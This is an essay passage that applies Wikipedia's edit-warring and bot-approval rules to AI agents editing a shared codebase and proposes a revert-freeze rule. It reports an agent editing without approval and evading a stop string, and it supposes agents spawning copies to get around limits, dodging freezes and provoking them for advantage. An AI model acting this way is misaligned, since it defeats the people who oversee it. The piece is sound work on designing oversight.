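- Several reverts in a row count as one if nobody else edits in between.
- Reverts from several accounts count together if one person operates them all.
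- A fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up usually counts as edit warring too.

Some reverts are exempt. Editors may undo their own edits, obvious vandalism, unambiguous spam, clear copyright violations, illegal content, and edits that violate a user's ban. They may also remove libelous or poorly sourced claims about living people, and they have wide latitude on their own user pages. Good-faith edits aren't vandalism, even if they're biased or mistaken, so neither of the shop's agents could claim that exemption.

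Suppose Ana adds a sentence to an article and Ben removes it. She restores it, he removes it again, and they continue until each has made three reverts. The sentence is then in the article, and Ben can't remove it without breaking the rule. He reached the limit first because Ana's original edit didn't count as a revert. Wikipedia therefore warns that the rule doesn't entitle anyone to three reverts, and administrators can act against either editor sooner. They can also limit an editor to one revert or forbid an editor to revert at all.

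### Talk pages, protection and blocks

Editors are supposed to settle the disagreement on the article's talk page. If they can't, they can ask for a third opinion or open a request for comment, which brings in other editors. Administrators can protect the page for a while or block editors who keep reverting. A first block usually lasts 24 hours, and later ones tend to be longer. The most serious disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of experienced editors whose decisions are binding.

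Each step assumes something about the people involved.

| Step | What it assumes | Does this hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-revert rule | Every editor has a stable identity, so others can count that editor's reverts | Often not, because agents share accounts and can start copies of themselves |
| Talk page | Editors remember what they discussed | Only if the harness gives the discussion to later sessions |
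| Protection | Editors wait for the dispute to end | Software can enforce the wait, but an agent may look for a way around it |
| Block | Editors dislike losing access | Uncertain, though a block stops an agent whether or not it minds |
| Arbitration | Both sides accept the same authority | Only if the people directing the agents do |

Penalties may deter agents somewhat. In FavorBench, deducting points for harm made GPT-6 Luna's favors less harmful. But a penalty can't deter a new session that has no information about it, so workspace operators should use blocks to prevent edits rather than count on deterrence.

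### Approval and emergency stops for bots

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes English Wikipedia's separate rules for bots, which are programs that make repetitive edits automatically. Before a bot can edit articles, its operator must apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, for permission to carry out one well-defined task. Any editor can raise concerns. In February 2013, for example, Addbot's operator applied to remove cross-language links that a central database had made redundant. It was the account's 32nd application, and the group approved it within two days.

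Approved bots edit from marked accounts, so other editors can recognize them and find their operators. Operators must respond to complaints, and the group can withdraw its approval if they don't. In an emergency, any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, without waiting for the operator.

A company could adopt most of this for its agents. It could give each agent an account marked with the agent's task and the name of the person responsible for it, and let anyone on duty suspend that account. Naming a person matters because a bot's explanation of its edits can be wrong. In 2016, a faulty bot called CyberBot II deleted parts of references while its edit summaries read "Rescuing 1 sources."

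### Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

A well-known study, *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017), suggested that bots often get into edit wars despite these rules. It covered edits to 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years and identified 1,549 bots. An edit counted as a revert if it restored an article to exactly the text of an earlier version.

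Over the ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each human editor reverted other people an average of three times. The bot average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. The researchers acknowledged that bots edit far more than people, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Bots also typically took about a month to revert each other. Still, the researchers concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement." They attributed this mostly to bots that maintained links between languages, and suggested that the problem had ended when the central database took over those links in 2013.

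Geiger and Halfaker challenged this conclusion the same year. They examined seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, which helped them work out what each bot had been doing. Under the earlier study's definition, Addbot's approved cleanup would have counted as 146,614 reverts of other bots in 20 days.

Many of the other reverts were equally harmless. Wikipedia uses redirects to send readers from alternative titles to an article. In February 2009, someone added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, someone else removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. The second update restored the redirect's earlier text, so it counted as one bot reverting another, even though both bots were running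 the same code for the same purpose.

Geiger and Halfaker then counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same article.

| Reverts between two bots on one article | Total reverts of this kind | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no reply | 528,104 | 94.0% |
| Two | 25,528 | 4.5% |
| More than two | 8,304 | 1.5% |

Sorting the reverts by purpose, using the bots' edit summaries, gave an estimate that about 0.5% were real conflict, and at most 4%. This differs from what Tsvetkova and colleagues found partly because they followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. With that method, two bots that tidy up after each other on thousands of different pages can seem to be in a long fight, even if neither ever returns to the same page.

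Counting mutual reverts by page helps identify conflicts between bots, but it isn't enough. In 30,642 cases, a bot reverted another bot's edit within 180 days and the pair had reverted each other more than once on that article. About 90% of these reverts were routine maintenance. Often, people had renamed an article back and forth, and the bots had updated the redirects each time.

A company that counts reversals in its repository should therefore exclude settings that change only because something else changes. Suppose one of the shop's agents switches on a "maintenance" notice before every update and another switches it off afterwards. The setting reverses all day, but nobody disagrees about it. If people keep changing their minds about when to update the shop, they need to settle that decision.

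### How real bot fights ended

Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 over how to write links in lists of mathematical topics. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form in its next daily update. The reverts stopped after someone raised the problem on a talk page and a developer fixed the code.

A bug in CyberBot II caused the most intense fight. In July 2016, the bot kept damaging references that AnomieBOT had repaired. The two bots made 41 reverts on one article in four days, and 396 across 15 pages. When editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

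RussBot and Cydebot reverted each other's edits because they had different instructions. Editors had agreed to rename a category of video games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles. But the administrator forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved the articles back. RussBot's developer noticed, corrected the page and wrote to Cydebot's developer.

Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, though the researchers could investigate English Wikipedia in more depth than the other editions. A human had to notice each conflict, which took more than two years in Mathbot's case. AI agents could do far more damage in that time than two bots reverting each other over the form of a link.

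### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

Wikipedia's editors applied the bot rules to an AI agent in March 2026. An account called TomWikiAssist had begun writing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and volunteers flagged its work as AI-generated. The Wikipedian reports that the account then identified itself as an agent built with Claude. According to Gizmodo, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. Editors blocked the account because it had never applied for approval as a bot, and the agent later called the block fair.

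One editor tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked its account. About a week later, it answered a question on its talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. An editor posted the string again, but it didn't work. The editor found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

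The agent then used its talk page to accuse the editor of harassment, and lost access to that page too. The block was a better emergency stop than the string because Wikipedia's software enforced it, so the agent's operator couldn't disable the block.

Later that month, Wikipedia editors stopped allowing text written by language models in new or existing articles, although people may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). To enforce the rule, editors have to recognize such text. Some editors argued that the existing ban on "bot-like editing" already covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person.

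The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation linked to OpenAI in October hadn't sought approval either. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's finding that almost all their edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. An operator can't answer for an agent unless people know who the operator is, but the foundation could say only that it believed OpenAI ran these agents, and it complained about the effort needed to trace them.

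These cases tested Wikipedia's rules on approval and blocking. None of them was an edit war, so they can't show how well the three-revert rule would work on AI agents.

### Why a daily limit suits people better than agents

Wikipedia usually requires bots to wait ten seconds between edits. It doesn't detect violations of the three-revert rule automatically, so an administrator has to notice them or receive a report. If that took 20 minutes, an agent reverting every ten seconds would have made 120 reverts. A workspace for agents should therefore count reverts itself and refuse any beyond the limit.

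But automatically enforcing a limit of three reverts per 24 hours could block necessary repairs and still let a conflict continue. The payments agent could use up its reverts in half a minute, then have to wait almost a day before it could revert again, even to repair a serious fault. It would have three more the next day, so if both agents used their full allowance every day, they could make 2,190 reverts in a year without breaking the limit. Much slower conflicts can also last for years. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other for two and a half years at an average of less than two reverts a month.

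A revert limit that resets after a day gives people time to calm down, sleep and read the talk page. An agent doesn't need to calm down, and waiting won't change its instructions, so its limit should reset when someone resolves the disagreement, however long that takes.

A limit per account fails because agents can make copies of themselves. If each account is allowed three reverts a day, a payments agent that started 20 subagents with separate accounts would gain 60 more. Wikipedia avoids this by counting reverts per person, and a company could count them across all of one developer's agents. However, the payments and search agents may both work for that developer and use the same account. Their reverts would then look like one editor undoing its own edits, which the three-revert rule allows.

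In a company's repository, Tsvetkova and colleagues' method would also miss fights between two agents that belong to the same developer, because it treats all bots with the same owner as one and excludes self-reverts. That is reasonable when those accounts are mostly successive versions of one bot. For a shared repository, it is safer to count how often a particular setting or passage changes back, whoever changes it.

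### A stopping rule for agents

Wikipedia's experience suggests the following rule, which nobody seems to have tested on AI agents:

1. **Count reversals of each item.** A change counts if it restores a value that another task had replaced. It also counts if a task changes an item again after another task has changed it, so the payments agent can't escape the rule by writing 61 instead of 60.
2. **After the first reversal, tell both agents about each other's tasks.** The change goes through, because one revert may be a perfectly good repair.
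3. **At the second, refuse the change and freeze the item.** Agents can still edit everything else in the file.
4. **Refer the dispute to the people who gave the orders.** The item stays frozen until they decide or approve a solution.

The shop's dispute would go like this:

| Time | Attempted change to the timeout | Reversals | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Payments agent: 30 to 60 | 0 | Accept |
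| 10:04 | Search agent: 60 to 5 | 0 | Accept |
| 10:06 | Payments agent: 5 to 60 | 1 | Accept, and tell both agents about the other's task |
| 10:07 | Search agent: 60 to 5 | 2 | Refuse, freeze the timeout and ask the people in charge |

Agents could end many disputes before the freeze by telling each other what they were instructed to do. RussBot and Cydebot fought only because one had outdated instructions, and Anthropic's migration agents often stopped fighting once they realized that the others had contradictory orders. Here, either agent could propose a separate `search_timeout_seconds` setting, which would satisfy both.

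Separating the two uses also ended a much harder dispute about Mathbot. Its lists linked to some pages that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage linking to, and other bots kept changing the links. Mathbot's developer thought the lists were useful as they were, and dozens of editors joined the argument. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed that the lists among the encyclopedia's articles would follow the guidelines and Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

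Agents could carry out a solution themselves if it fulfills both agents' instructions and passes the tests. If one agent would have to abandon its instructions, the person who gave them should agree first. If the two people disagree, their manager can decide in a company, or the maintainer in an open-source project. This is simpler than settling disputes on Wikipedia, where the volunteers have no boss.

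The rule needs exemptions, like Wikipedia's for vandalism, but agents shouldn't decide when an exemption applies. The migration agents quickly assumed that others were sabotaging them, so they might have called any rival's change vandalism. A program could instead grant exemptions for changes it can verify, such as removing an exposed password.

The freeze must also be outside the agents' control, for the same reason that the block on TomWikiAssist worked better than the string of characters. Even then, the search agent could hardcode a 5-second timeout in `search.js`. That might be a good solution or a way to evade the freeze, so someone should review any change that stops using a frozen setting.

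STORM's short reservations wouldn't end this kind of dispute. They guarantee a rejected agent its turn to write, so the shop's agents would take turns changing the number.

### Does freezing reward whoever acted last?

A freeze leaves one side's version in place. In the example, the timeout stays at 60, which favors the payments agent until someone makes a decision. An agent that knows the rule could start a dispute early so that its own change is the last one accepted. Wikipedia's editors are familiar with the complaint that a freeze keeps the wrong version, and the edit warring policy links to an essay about it, "The Wrong Version."

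On Wikipedia, protecting a page doesn't endorse the version on it, and the people who settle the shop's dispute should likewise ignore which value happened to be frozen. This works well if they decide within half an hour. Over a weekend, though, a frozen 60-second timeout could make search nearly unusable, even if nobody had endorsed it.

The workspace could instead restore the value from before the dispute, 30 seconds, so that neither agent gains by acting last. But an agent that preferred the old value could get it back by provoking a freeze, and 30 seconds was already too short for the slow banks. Restoring an old version of code is even riskier, since other agents may have started to rely on the new one.

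For important settings, people could choose a fallback value in advance. The shop's staff might decide to set the timeout to 40 whenever agents dispute it, which lets most payments through without making search unbearable. No agent could then change the result by acting first or last. But an agent that preferred 40 could still provoke a freeze, so the workspace should record which tasks repeatedly cause freezes.

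Freezing the wrong value is usually better than letting the agents keep reverting each other. If the timeout keeps switching between 60 and 5, payments and search both become unreliable, and staff can't easily tell which value caused a particular failure. Freezing it at 60 is bad for search, but the effects are predictable and payments work. For ordinary settings without a fallback, the value from before the dispute is probably the fairest choice if the tests still pass. For code, freezing the latest version that passes the tests is safer.
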